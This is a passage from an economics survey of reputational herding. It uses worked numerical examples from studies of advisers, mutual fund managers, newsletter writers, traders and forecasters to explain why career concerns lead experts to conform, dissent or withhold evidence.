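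Suppose she recommends every project with a better than even chance of success. Those projects have an average chance of 62.5 percent. Outsiders see only whether a recommended project succeeded. The probability they assign to her being able rises from 0.50 to 0.56 after a success and falls to 0.40 after a failure. It averages 0.50 over all the projects she recommends. But for a project that she thinks has exactly an even chance, it averages 0.48, while advising against the project would leave it at 0.50. Outsiders can't see that this was one of her less confident recommendations, so they judge a failure as if she had been more confident than she was. She therefore raises her threshold for recommending a project, in this example to 52.5 percent.

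Lukyanov and colleagues find that protecting her after a failure, for instance by guaranteeing that she keeps her job, is cheaper than paying her a bonus for success. When a project is near her bar, success and failure are about equally likely, so a euro promised after either one has about the same effect on her decision. But most of the projects she recommends are well above the bar and usually succeed, so the organisation would pay a success bonus mainly for advice it would have received anyway. In the example, protection costs 39 percent less at the best target, a bar of about 50.8 percent. That target still leaves her slightly too cautious, because removing the remaining caution would cost more than it brings in.

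This explanation depends on the adviser being more or less confident than outsiders realise. When outsiders know as much as she does, her reputation on average stays at its starting value whatever she advises, so she avoids being judged only if she dislikes the risk. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) study a case like this in *Endogenous Vindication*. An expert who has found a project promising can issue or withhold a certificate that the client needs to go ahead. The project succeeds only if it is good and the client works hard enough.

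If the client puts in little effort, people can blame him for a failure, so it hurts the expert's reputation less. Suppose that half of experts are able, and that able experts assess projects correctly 90 percent of the time and others 60 percent. The expert's reputation, meaning the probability that he is able, starts at 0.50. If a good project succeeds 30 percent of the time because the client makes little effort, a failure lowers the expert's reputation to 0.47. If the client works hard and a good project succeeds 80 percent of the time, a failure lowers it to 0.35. A success raises it to 0.60 in both cases.

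Making effort easier for clients can therefore reduce the supply of advice. Clients work harder and their projects become more productive, but an expert who is worried enough about her future income may stop certifying projects. Lowering a project's fixed set-up cost doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't change how hard the client works. And if the value of the expert's career rises in proportion to her reputation, she issues every certificate that a client would act on.

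Experts can also make themselves harder to judge by giving vaguer advice. In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) models an expert who can recommend an action to everyone or only under a certain condition, such as a particular symptom, and relates the model to the early COVID-19 pandemic. Only a competent expert's condition is informative, so people learn about her competence only if she names one. In one example, the expert has a 25 percent chance of being competent, and her condition would raise the chance of a correct decision from 50 to 60 percent. She leaves it out if she values a perfect reputation more than about three times as much as a correct decision. The example assumes that she loses more from a fall in reputation than she gains from an equal rise.

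Senior experts are often said to be the most cautious, and Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, offer an explanation. They assume that an organisation is more likely to follow a risky recommendation if the expert has a high reputation. Her failures and her successes are then both more likely to come to light, and in the model the two effects on her caution cancel exactly. Her extra caution comes entirely from a separate assumption, that as her reputation rises, a failure hurts her more relative to how much a success helps her. That is plausible for someone already near the top, but Lukyanov and Vlasova also give examples in which it fails and caution can fall as reputation rises.

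This kind of caution also depends on whether experts know their own ability. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, the adviser is as unsure of her ability as everyone else is. Lukyanov and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Chen in which the adviser privately knows her ability and may recommend too many risky projects instead of too few.

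## Fund managers and newsletter writers: when dissent signals ability

In the models where Ben copied Ann and the growth forecaster hid the strength of her signal, neither Ben nor the forecaster knew how able they were. Real professionals usually have some idea of their own ability. A fund manager can look back on years of her own decisions and the reasons for them, which her employer mostly never saw. An expert who knows how able she is may have a reason to dissent, because dissent can make her look able.

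### Why boldness looks like ability

Suppose two economists forecast growth, and the prior is again centred on 2 percent with a standard deviation of one point. The standard deviation of their private signals is half a point for the abler economist and two points for the other. By the formula for the honest forecast, the abler economist gives her signal a weight of 80 percent and the other gives hers 20 percent. If both get a signal of 4 percent, the abler one forecasts 3.6 percent and the other 2.4 percent.

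An evaluator who trusts both kinds of forecaster to be honest can therefore learn something from a forecast before the growth figure is out. If he starts by giving a forecaster an even chance of being the abler kind, a forecast of 2 percent lowers his estimate to 33 percent, and a forecast of 3 percent raises it to 77 percent. The less able economist's honest forecast of 2.4 would put his estimate at 40 percent, so she is tempted to publish 3 instead.

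Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, explain why able people can't easily distinguish themselves from imitators. If only real experts took some action, anyone who took it would get a perfect reputation, so "quacks" would take it too. In their model, an analyst who knows his own competence chooses when to make a prediction. Predicting lowers his reputation until the outcome is known, while keeping quiet slowly raises it. A quack will gamble on a prediction only if a top reputation is worth much more to him than a fairly good one.

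Brett Trueman's 1994 model of stock analysts is an early example of herding through imitation. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, class it as a model of reputational herding. Each analyst knows her own ability, but investors have to judge it from the forecasts and the company's earnings. Trueman found that analysts may stay closer to prior expectations than their information warrants and may repeat forecasts others have already published. Less able analysts have more reason to copy, since an earlier forecast may have come from someone better, so the model predicts that herding varies with ability rather than age.

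### When Ann and Ben know their own ability

The outcome eventually exposes some bluffs, but it doesn't remove the temptation to bluff. In a variant of the Ann and Ben example, each knows whether they are smart. The other numbers are unchanged, with an even prior and independent errors. Ann invests, and she has a 70 percent chance of being right.

If Ben is smart and has a bad signal, he puts the chance of high demand at 21 percent and stays out. If he is dumb, he knows his signal is worthless, so he relies on Ann's decision and puts the chance at 70 percent. He would then invest if he cared about profits.

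But if every dumb manager always followed, only smart ones would dissent. Employers would take any dissenter to be smart, even one who turned out to be wrong, so a dumb Ben would always want to dissent. In equilibrium, he dissents about 27 percent of the time, which makes dissenting and following equally good for him.

| Employers' estimate that Ben is smart | Ben did the same as Ann | Ben did the opposite |
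|---|---|---|
| Ben was right | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Ben was wrong | 0.12 | 0.27 |

When Ben didn't know his ability and smart managers saw the same signal, being wrong alone hurt his reputation most. Here being wrong along with Ann hurts it more, because most dumb managers follow. If a success earns his company 1 and a failure loses it 1, each time dumb Ben bluffs by dissenting costs the company 0.4 on average.

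In the model in *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999), managers herd if they have no private information about their ability and anti-herd, inefficiently, if they have enough of it. Managers plausibly learn about their ability over time, so the model predicts that they will herd early in their careers and anti-herd later.

The same motive can make people bad at taking advice. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, found that decision makers who care about their reputation contradict the prior belief and other people's recommendations too often. Some don't consult advisers at all, even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome foresee this and bias what they recommend.

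Self-knowledge doesn't always lead to dissent, though. Dasgupta and Sarafidis (2005) modelled managers who all have the same information about a firm's problems and differ in how well they can carry out a solution. Those managers know their own ability and still ignore it, along with everything else they privately know, when they choose which task to take on. (This holds in every equilibrium in which they don't randomise.)

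### Bold youth, stubborn age

Prendergast and Stole (1996) predicted the opposite about age in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*. In their model, a manager invests in one project over many years and keeps receiving new information about it. He knows how precise his information is and wants to look like a fast learner, but the market has to judge that precision from how he changes his investment.

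The two economists show how a fast learner revises her estimates. Suppose each gets a new signal every year about the same unchanging quantity and revises her estimate honestly. The standard deviation of the revision, in percentage points, is as follows.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler economist | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Less able economist | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

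In the first year, the abler economist changes her mind twice as much as the other. After that she changes it less, because she is already close to the truth while the other is still learning. A large revision therefore suggests ability early in a career, but later it suggests that the earlier estimates were poor. In Prendergast and Stole's model, this leads a manager to exaggerate his information when he is young and later to refuse to change course when he should. Prendergast and Stole stress that this result doesn't depend on how steeply pay rises with reputation, a factor that matters a great deal in Smirnov and Starkov's model of quacks.

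### The value of being the only able one

Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, kept much closer to Scharfstein and Stein's model but changed what the labour market rewards. They assumed that an expert is worth most if she is the only smart one. A bank with one smart currency analyst may pay little for a second who would tell it the same things.

In the original Ann and Ben example, neither manager knows their own ability, and smart managers see the same signal. When Ben's signal conflicts with Ann's, he can expect a reputation of 0.50 if he follows her and 0.33 if he dissents. The 0.50 combines a 0.33 chance that both are smart with a 0.17 chance that only he is. The 0.33 from dissenting is entirely the chance that only he is smart, since two smart managers would have agreed. He therefore stops herding once being the only smart manager is worth about twice as much to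 him as being one of two.

Effinger and Polborn show that a large enough premium for being the only able expert can produce anti-herding, where an expert contradicts an earlier one. This incentive comes from competition between experts, so it would be the same for a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old facing the same rivals.

### What happens to young fund managers who stand out

Mutual funds pool savers' money and pay a manager to invest it. Outsiders can see what she bought, how those investments performed and whether she kept her job. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) followed 453 managers who had sole charge of an American share fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994, which gave 1,320 observations, one per fund per year. The managers' average age was 44, with most ages estimated from the year the manager left college.

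They counted a manager as dismissed if she stopped running the fund and by the following year was managing less money than before, or none. This happened in 15.5 percent of cases, though some of these managers must have left by choice.

A bad year raised the risk of dismissal more for young managers. Earning ten percentage points less than the average manager, after adjusting for the fund's exposure to the market, raised the chance of dismissal by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age and by 14 for one ten years younger.

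Young managers also gained little job security from a very good year. Among those under 45, each percentage point below the market raised the chance of dismissal by about 1.7 points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. A young manager who makes an even bet on finishing ten points ahead or ten points behind therefore raises her chance of dismissal by about 7 points on average. The same bet has almost no effect on the chance of dismissal for managers aged 45 and over.

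That gives young managers a reason to avoid risk, but it doesn't show that employers mind dissent itself. To test this, Chevalier and Ellison compared managers with similar returns and asked whether the ones with unusual portfolios lost their jobs more often. They measured unusualness in three ways:

- how far the fund's shares of ten industry sectors were from the average for funds of its type;
- how far its *unsystematic risk*, the part of its ups and downs that the market doesn't explain, was from the average;
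- how far its sensitivity to the market as a whole was from the average.

The table gives the change in the chance of dismissal, in percentage points, when a fund is one standard deviation more unusual. For sectors, one standard deviation is a moderate change, such as moving 7 or 8 percent of the fund from an underweighted sector to an overweighted one.

| Manager | Unusual sectors | Unusual level of risk | Unusual market sensitivity |
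|---|---|---|---|
| Age 35, behind the market | +4.5 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| Age 35, ahead of the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Age 45, behind the market | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Age 45, ahead of the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Only three of these figures are statistically significant: the sector and risk figures for 35-year-olds who fell behind the market, and the sector figure for 45-year-olds who did. They are also the most useful here, because the theories make different predictions about managers who fail alone. If dissent signalled ability, as it did for the Ben who knew his own, a manager who failed with an unusual portfolio would be less likely to lose her job than one who failed with an ordinary portfolio. She was more likely to lose it, particularly at 35, so employers behaved more like those in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

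They may also have had a simpler reason. Fund companies sell investors a particular style, and investors complain if the manager does something else. Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's flagship Magellan fund, bet heavily on technology shares in 1995 and beat 80 percent of growth funds. In 1996 he moved into bonds and cash, fell six percentage points behind the market and left after much criticism in the press. Chevalier and Ellison cite a *New York Times* analysis that blamed his methods more than his results.

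Younger managers held more conventional portfolios. In 1,835 observations from 1992 to 1995, a manager ten years younger than average was 11 or 12 percent closer to the typical fund on each of the three measures. A manager ten years older than average took about 7 percent more unsystematic risk. The differences were modest, and age, fund size, fund type and year together explained only about a tenth of the variation in how unusual portfolios were.

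Avoiding risk can require a fund manager to dissent. The typical fund takes some unsystematic risk, so a young manager who wanted to minimize that risk would copy the whole market, which would make her look different from her peers.

Bold managers have a small advantage in promotion. A 35-year-old who beat the market with an unusual mix of sectors was 1.9 percentage points more likely to move to a job managing more money. However, the data included only 38 promotions, and dismissal was the greater concern for most managers.

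Young managers may be bolder in other respects. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* later modeled fund managers and predicts that new ones prefer investments that pay off quickly, because these reveal skill sooner and a manager who turns out to lack it can leave the business. The paper finds support for this in data on American funds. A young manager can hold the same sectors as everyone else and still choose shares within them that she expects to pay off quickly.

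### Newsletters that follow Value Line

Investment newsletters advise subscribers on, for example, how much of their money to keep in shares. The best known is the *Value Line Investment Survey*, so other newsletter writers can easily compare their advice with its recommendation and follow it. Graham (1999), in *Herding among investment newsletters*, examined which writers do this.

His model predicts more herding when analysts have a high reputation, when they have low ability, when able analysts tend to receive similar signals, or when strong public information contradicts what an analyst privately believes. In his data, newsletter writers were more likely to herd on Value Line's advice under each of the first three conditions.

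The result on ability fits with able people dissenting more, but it would also appear if nobody cared about reputation. This is because a writer with weak evidence of her own should give more weight to a respected public source, just as the less able economist gave more weight to the prior.

The result on reputation is harder to explain that way, because someone with a good record seems to have more reason to trust herself. One explanation is that she has more to lose. Other papers differ on which consideration is stronger. In *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), intermediaries with good reputations gather their own information and those with poor reputations herd, which is consistent with *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*.

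Newsletters may also be a poor place to look for signals of ability, since their writers may have little. In *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations*, Graham and Harvey examined the advice of 237 newsletters from 1980 to 1992. Only a few appeared to beat a fixed portfolio of equal risk. Their *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (1997) covers 326 newsletter strategies from 1983 to 1995. It found that newsletters as a group had no special information about where the market was going, although those on a winning streak might have some.

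### Which model fits

The fund data are evidence against Prendergast and Stole's prediction that young managers will be impetuous. Their model assumes that young managers know how good they are before their employers do. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that in this industry both find out at the same time.

The data are weaker evidence about jaded old-timers. Prendergast and Stole's theory is about how much a manager changes her own investments from year to year, whereas Chevalier and Ellison measured how much her investments differed from other managers'. A manager who settled on an unusual portfolio at 40 and refuses to change it at 60 is bold by Chevalier and Ellison's measure but jaded by Prendergast and Stole's.

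Avery and Chevalier's model fits the age pattern best, since it allows for herding early in a career and boldness later. But this fit is weaker support than an independent test would be, because Judith Chevalier co-wrote both papers and they came out in the same year. Also, the data show only that older managers are less conventional than younger ones. Their portfolios would count as anti-herding only if they were more unusual than the managers' own evidence justified, and outsiders can't see that evidence. Older managers may just be freer to act on what they know.

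Graham's finding on reputation doesn't fit as easily if a high reputation usually comes with age. But fund managers worry about being dismissed, while newsletter writers worry about losing subscribers. A famous writer may therefore herd to keep her subscribers, while a fund manager of the same age feels secure enough to dissent.

Several explanations for the age difference among fund managers don't involve signalling. One is that employers weed out weak managers over time, so those who last may be more skilled and may hold unusual portfolios because they have better information. But in a companion paper, Chevalier and Ellison found that younger managers seemed to earn slightly better returns than older ones, though they call this evidence fairly weak.

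Fund companies may also replace managers to please investors. When a fund had done badly, replacing its manager appeared to cut the resulting outflow of investors' money by about half. Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (2014), in *Performance Isn't Everything*, also found that managers' careers depend largely on returns and on the money flowing in or out. But investors did not react more strongly when a young manager left than when an older one did, so the wish to please investors doesn't explain why companies are harder on young managers.

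Pay could explain some of the difference, but Chevalier and Ellison had no data on managers' contracts. Firms tie chief executives' pay more closely to results as retirement approaches, and if fund companies do something similar, older managers would have more to gain from an unusual bet that succeeded. Wealth could have the same effect. A 55-year-old with savings can cope with losing her job more easily than a 30-year-old with a mortgage, so she may take more risks even if both rate their own ability equally.

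## A long line of advisers on the same question: why learning stops short

A fund manager's employer wants to know whether she is skilled, but most people who listen to experts care more about the question itself, such as whether a project will succeed. Many experts may already have answered it, each after hearing the earlier answers. If each added a little honest evidence, a long enough line of experts would leave almost no doubt. But when advisers care about their reputations, those after the first one or two can fail to add any evidence.

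### Twenty-one advisers in turn

Suppose a company asks 21 advisers whether a project will succeed. Success and failure are equally likely at the start, each adviser's private signal is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If they all answered honestly without seeing one another's answers, the majority would be wrong only 2.6 percent of the time.

Now suppose the advisers answer in turn and in public, and each wants only to look able. Like the single manager in the first section, an adviser reveals her signal only while the chance of success, judging by the earlier answers, is between 30 and 70 percent. A "yes" from the first adviser raises that chance to exactly 70 percent. If the second adviser's signal is bad, her own estimate falls back to 50 percent, and neither answer is better for her. Suppose she is honest in such a tie and says "no". The two answers then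 cancel, and the third adviser is in the same position as the first. But if the second adviser also says "yes", the estimate rises to 84 percent, and every later adviser says "yes" whatever her signal.

The line therefore herds as soon as one answer leads by two. Take the advisers in pairs. Both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09; otherwise they cancel out and the next pair decides. The chance that the herd settles on the wrong answer is

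0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.155

or about 16 percent. The herd starts after three or four advisers on average, and the other 17 or so contribute nothing. A majority of just five independent advisers would be wrong about as often.

The result depends on what an adviser does in a tie.

| In a tie, an adviser | Chance of a wrong herd |
|---|---|
| reports her own signal | 16% |
| tosses a coin | 25% |
| repeats the previous answer | 30% |

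The chance is also about 25 percent if everyone starts out thinking success is very slightly more likely than failure. A single "yes" is then enough to start a herd, although a herd on "no" still requires a lead of two.

A listener who assumed that 21 matching answers were independent would put the chance that they are all wrong at about one in 50 million. If only the first two advisers used their own evidence, the chance is 16 percent.

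Career concerns aren't needed to produce these figures. Owners investing their own money would herd in the same way if they gained as much from a success as they lost from a failure. Career concerns can make learning worse when some evidence is stronger than other evidence, because a line of investors can then correct some mistakes that a line of advisers may not.

### What it takes to reach the truth

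Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied long lines of people who each choose after seeing earlier choices. Such a line eventually reaches the truth if everyone wants to be right about the same question and signals are *unbounded*, meaning that some are strong enough to outweigh any prior. Each person's choice then always depends, at least slightly, on her own signal. Signals that are right 70 percent of the time are bounded, because anyone holding one would still follow a consensus that is 84 percent likely to be right.

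To see how unbounded signals help, suppose signals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 if the project will succeed and on −1 if it will fail. After a run of "yes" answers, everyone is 99 percent sure of success. The next person will say "no" only if their signal is below about −2.3. About one person in ten gets such a signal if the project will fail, compared with about one in 2,000 if it will succeed.

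Someone therefore soon dissents from a false consensus, and her dissent carries weight because it would be very unlikely if the consensus were true. A single "no" cuts the estimate from 99 to 33 percent. *Social learning equilibria* (2012) shows that the principle holds in many settings besides people choosing in a fixed order. Whenever signals are unbounded and rational people herd, they herd on the best action.

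But correction can be slow, because once people are 99.9 percent sure, only about 7 in 1,000 would contradict a false consensus. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, found that people always learn more slowly from each other's actions than they would from the signals themselves, and much more slowly when signals follow a bell curve. For some kinds of signal, people do eventually stop choosing wrongly, but the expected time until they stop is infinite.

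Smith and Sørensen found that learning can also stall when people have different preferences. It can reach a point where no one can draw a decisive lesson from the record of past choices, and people keep splitting between two actions forever.

Doubts about the evidence can also limit learning. Huang (2024), in *Learning About Informativeness*, supposes that everyone draws on one source that may be worthless, such as a set of product reviews. If worthless reviews rarely look extreme, they too can produce a lasting consensus. People with a good source may then all settle on the right action without ever becoming sure that it is right.

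Letting people act many times and watch each other throughout doesn't always help either. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, shows that the slowest learner in such a network can't learn faster than a fixed rate, however many people are in it. People must usually go along with their neighbours to avoid mistakes, but must sometimes go against them to give them new information. This limit holds even if everyone follows a plan designed to help the group, so selfishness doesn't explain it.

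### Why strong evidence goes unheard

Career concerns lead an adviser in the line to want the evaluator to think her signal was good, rather than to be right for its own sake. This makes her wary of strong evidence against the prevailing view.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model this in *Professional advice*. An adviser's signal is a number from −1, the strongest evidence that the project will fail, to +1, the strongest evidence that it will succeed. Suppose half of advisers are able, the other half receive pure noise that is equally likely to be any number in that range, and nobody knows which advisers are able. An able adviser's signals lean toward the truth and are on the correct side of zero 75 percent of the time. For the average adviser, the figure is 62.5 percent. In the model, errors are independent, so an adviser can't look better or worse just by agreeing with other able people.

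If success and failure are equally likely, the first adviser says "yes" when her signal is positive and "no" when it is negative. She can't credibly report how strong the signal is because, like the growth forecaster, she would be tempted to misstate this if the evaluator trusted her to report it exactly. If she says "yes", the chance of success rises to 62.5 percent.

The second adviser has a signal of −1 and now thinks the project has only a 36 percent chance of success, so "no" would probably be right. But suppose the evaluator takes "no" to mean a signal of −1. An able adviser never receives −1 when the project is going to succeed, so her reputation would fall to zero if the project succeeded. If it failed, her reputation would rise to 0.67. Her expected reputation from saying "no" is therefore 0.43, while an uninformative "yes" would leave it at 0.50.

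A strong sign of failure is a reason to doubt the second adviser's ability, because earlier evidence made success more likely and the signal is therefore more likely to be noise. She doesn't want the evaluator to know she received it, and neither does anyone with milder evidence of failure. The second adviser therefore says "yes" whatever her signal, and so does everyone after her. The whole line is wrong 37.5 percent of the time, as often as the first adviser alone. If 21 such advisers each reported the direction of their signals independently, the majority would be wrong about 12 percent of the time.

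By comparison, an investor who has the same evidence but only wants to be right would still say "no" after one "yes" if her signal were below −0.5. She gets such a signal 34 percent of the time if the project will fail and 16 percent if it will succeed. Her dissent would lower the chance of success to 43 percent, and later investors could switch to "no". Because the signals in this model are bounded, even a line of investors isn't certain to reach the truth. But an investor's signal remains useful until the chance of success passes 75 percent.

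### How even opinion must be

A line of advisers becomes silent much sooner than that. Write *q* for the chance of success before an adviser speaks and *E* for her average ability, measured from 0 for pure noise to 1, so that it is one half in the example. Suppose she says "yes" if her signal is above some threshold *a* and "no" otherwise. An adviser whose signal is exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two answers, which requires

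q / (1 − q) = [(1 − aE) / (1 + aE)] × [(2 − (1 − a)E) / (2 + (1 − a)E)] × [(2 + (1 + a)E) / (2 − (1 + a)E)]

When *E* is one half, the right-hand side never exceeds 1.028, whatever the threshold. Advice is therefore credible only if *q* is at most about 0.507 and, by symmetry, at least about 0.493. Even a slight lean in opinion is enough to leave an adviser with nothing credible to say.

The range is wider for advisers with better reputations. With an average ability of 0.9, an adviser stays credible until the chance of success reaches about 57 percent. As *E* approaches 1, the formula simplifies to (3 + a) / (3 − a), which is always below 2. So if *q* is above two thirds or below one third, no adviser is credible, whatever her reputation.

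Advisers behave oddly just inside the limit. Suppose the chance of success is 50.5 percent and the average ability is one half. The equilibrium threshold that Ottaviani and Sørensen examine is 0.329, so an adviser with weak evidence of success says "no". An adviser at the threshold puts the chance of success at 59 percent, yet finds the two answers equally attractive. Because "yes" implies strong evidence, it would leave her reputation at 0.62 if she were right and 0.25 if she were wrong. "No" covers two thirds of all signals and is safer, since it would leave her reputation at 0.57 if she were right and 0.40 if she were wrong.

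An investor's dissent becomes stronger evidence as opinion turns against it, because only someone with a strong signal would still dissent. The opposite happens with advisers, because one who says "no" may just be playing safe. Her "no" therefore lowers the estimate only from 50.5 to 42 percent, whereas a "yes" would raise it to 67 percent.

Because the threshold depends on reputation, a more reputable adviser can give less informative advice. A "yes" from an adviser with an average ability of 0.50 raises the chance of success from the same 50.5 percent to 67.06 percent, while a "yes" from one with an average of 0.49 raises it to 67.07 percent. The difference is tiny, but a client who needed a chance of success between those two figures before investing would find only the weaker adviser's advice useful.

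### How general is the silence?

In the general version of the model, the state can be anywhere on a scale from −1 to +1 instead of just success or failure, much as growth can range from well below normal to well above it. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that an adviser can still send at most two different messages, and that she can't send any informative message once opinion is concentrated closely enough around a value other than zero. If everyone is nearly sure that growth will be above normal, every adviser wants the evaluator to think her signal was positive, so they would all send the same message.

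In a long line of advisers, informative messages gradually concentrate opinion until advisers stop saying anything informative. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, unless the true state is exactly zero, only a finite number of advisers say anything informative. The result requires that advisers' average abilities don't shrink toward zero and that each informative message contains a minimum amount of information. Without the second requirement, the line might go on forever, with each adviser revealing less than the last. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody reveals anything, because listeners expect no information.

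The limit of two messages depends on assumptions about noise. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct an example with three messages by assuming that noise tends to be extreme, which makes a moderate answer more attractive. The limit still holds if the adviser also cares about her client's decision, as long as she cares enough about her reputation.

Letting advisers give exact numbers instead of "yes" or "no" may not solve this problem. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, advisers can name any number, but listeners still learn no more than a direction. Ivo Welch pointed out that if analysts could give exact numbers, each report might reveal its author's signal, and the latest report could then combine everyone's evidence. He therefore studied recommendations such as "buy", "hold" and "sell", which are coarse by design.

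### Overwhelming evidence and self-knowledge

The silence in *Professional advice* depends on signals being bounded. If the prior and the signals follow bell curves, as in the growth example, a single forecaster can always say whether her signal was above or below the shared expectation, however certain everyone was. Even so, a long line of such forecasters may not find the truth.

Once the first forecaster has said "above", opinion about growth no longer follows a bell curve, so the result for a single forecaster doesn't automatically apply to the second. If each forecaster could keep saying "above" or "below", listeners would keep learning about growth. If opinion were stuck at 2 percent while true growth was 3 percent, 84 percent of signals would be above 2, and listeners would notice that forecasters were saying "above" much more often than "below".

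Ottaviani and Sørensen give a simpler example in which unbounded signals do lead to learning. Some advisers find conclusive proof of success or failure, while the rest have only suggestive evidence. After a run of "yes" answers, an adviser says "no" only if she has proof of failure, and she is willing to because she knows she'll turn out to be right. A single "no" therefore settles the question, and each further "yes" makes success more certain.

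This relies on advisers' errors being independent. Suppose instead that two able advisers always see the same evidence, as in the original example of Ann and Ben. Half of advisers are able, and able advisers find proof 15 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the others. The first adviser has said "yes" based on suggestive evidence, and the second has proof that the project will fail.

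If the second adviser reveals proof that the project will fail, the evaluator will know that she and the first adviser can't both be able. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, her reputation will be 0.44. If she says "yes" to an evaluator who expects her to report any proof she has, her reputation will be 0.51, even though the project is certain to fail. So she conceals the proof, and the line of advisers can't correct its mistake. She would be more willing to reveal the proof if able advisers were much more likely than others to find it, or if the first adviser had a poor reputation.

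Learning can also continue if advisers know exactly how reliable their own signals are. Suppose half of advisers know that their signals are right 90 percent of the time, and the rest know that theirs are worthless. Errors are again independent. Able advisers report their signals, even against a strong consensus. The others imitate them by saying "no" about as often, which is about 10 percent of the time when nearly everyone is sure of success.

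If the consensus is right, about 90 percent of all advisers will say "yes". If it is wrong, only about half will, because most able advisers will say "no". After enough reports, listeners can therefore tell whether the consensus is right. They might not be able to learn this from a line of investors with the same signals, since no investor would act on a contrary signal once the consensus was more than 90 percent likely to be right. Career concerns help in the advisers' case because able advisers want to distinguish themselves.

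But few people know their ability perfectly. Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo (2010), in *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding*, compare two results about partial self-knowledge. In Avery and Chevalier's model, an expert will dissent from any given consensus if she knows enough about her own ability. Amil Dasgupta and Andrea Prat (2008) show that for any given degree of partial self-knowledge, a strong enough consensus will still make her conform, if being right helps her reputation more than appearing confident.

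In a long line of advisers, the second result matters more. Each informative report tends to strengthen the consensus, but an adviser's own knowledge of her ability does not grow with it. Even an adviser with good reason to trust herself may eventually face a consensus so strong that she concludes she was wrong about both the project and her ability.

### Markets with career concerns

Financial markets have a protection against herding that lines of advisers lack. When many people buy a share, its price rises. A trader with bad news may agree that the company is probably sound but still think the share is too expensive, so she sells and her information reaches the market. In standard models of such trading, the price eventually reaches the share's true value.

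Dasgupta and Prat (2004), in *Asset Price Dynamics When Traders Care About Reputation*, found that this protection fails if the traders are fund managers who also care about looking able. As the price approaches the true value, trading on private information becomes less profitable, but the damage to a manager's reputation from selling a share that turns out well doesn't shrink. Even a slight concern for reputation therefore eventually outweighs the profit, and managers stop acting on their signals. Roider and Voskort tested the short version of this theory in the laboratory.

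In one of Dasgupta and Prat's examples, an asset is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing. Half of the managers have perfectly accurate signals, the other half have worthless ones, and none knows which kind she has. A quarter of trades come from people who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash. Managers give trading profits a weight of 0.4 and reputation a weight of 0.6. They follow their signals when the price is between about 14 and 86 cents.

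The price starts at 50 cents. The first purchase raises it to 69 cents, the second to 83 and the third to 91. If the next manager has a bad signal, she thinks the asset is worth only 78 cents on average.

- Selling would earn her 13 cents on average and buying would lose her 13. With a weight of 0.4, the difference is worth about 0.11 to her.
- If she sells, the evaluator will assume she had a bad signal. She can expect a reputation of 0.15, against 0.50 if she buys as everyone expects. With a weight of 0.6, the difference is worth about 0.21.

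She buys, and so does every manager after her, whatever their signals. These trades add no information, so the price stays at 91 cents. In about 9 percent of such cases, the asset is worth nothing.

*Professional advice* left open the possibility that advisers keep revealing ever weaker information forever. Dasgupta and Prat prove a stronger result in this respect. In their market, managers' trades reveal nothing once the price is close enough to either extreme, setting aside equilibria in which bad news makes a manager more likely to buy. The price also does not reach the true value when there are many possible values and signals of varying strength, as long as no signal completely rules out any value.

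Judging managers against each other may persuade some to go against the crowd early on, but it doesn't restore honest trading. The last manager in line can't affect anyone else's reputation with her trade, so she is as tempted to conform as before, and will do so if the price is extreme.

In this basic model, investors can't profit from the market's failure to learn. A price of 91 cents is correct on average, given the information available to the market, even though it never moves to $1 or $0. Prices become predictably wrong if managers' concern for their reputations affects what they pay. This happens in the version by Dasgupta and colleagues because dealers with market power can charge managers for the boost to their reputations. The results would be similar with competitive dealers who dislike risk. After a run of purchases, managers overpay for a share because buying it makes them look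 able. The price tends to rise further in the short run and fall back when the true value emerges.

Some evidence fits that version. Dasgupta, Prat and Michela Verardo examined American portfolio managers' holdings from 1983 to 2004. They report that shares institutions had bought for at least three quarters in a row later did worse than the market, and shares they had sold for as long did better. An investor who bought shares that institutions had been selling for five quarters or more, and bet against those they had been buying for as long, would have earned about 5 to 11 percent a year more than standard measures of risk explain. But managers who overreacted to news would leave a similar pattern, so these returns alone don't show that reputation was the cause.

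## Economic forecasters and forecasting contests: the reward for standing out

Advisers in a long line herd because going against the consensus and being wrong would hurt them. Economic forecasters can also gain by going against it and being right. Newspapers and magazines publish surveys of their forecasts and celebrate whoever came closest. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, typically runs an article about the most accurate forecaster in its half-yearly survey. A forecaster who wants that article has to predict something different from everyone else.

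### A prize for the closest forecast

Ottaviani and Sørensen model such a survey as a winner-take-all contest. A very large number of forecasters, all with equally precise signals, publish at the same time. Those who turn out to be exactly right share the prize, so each forecaster wants to maximise

chance that she is right / number of forecasters who would be right with her

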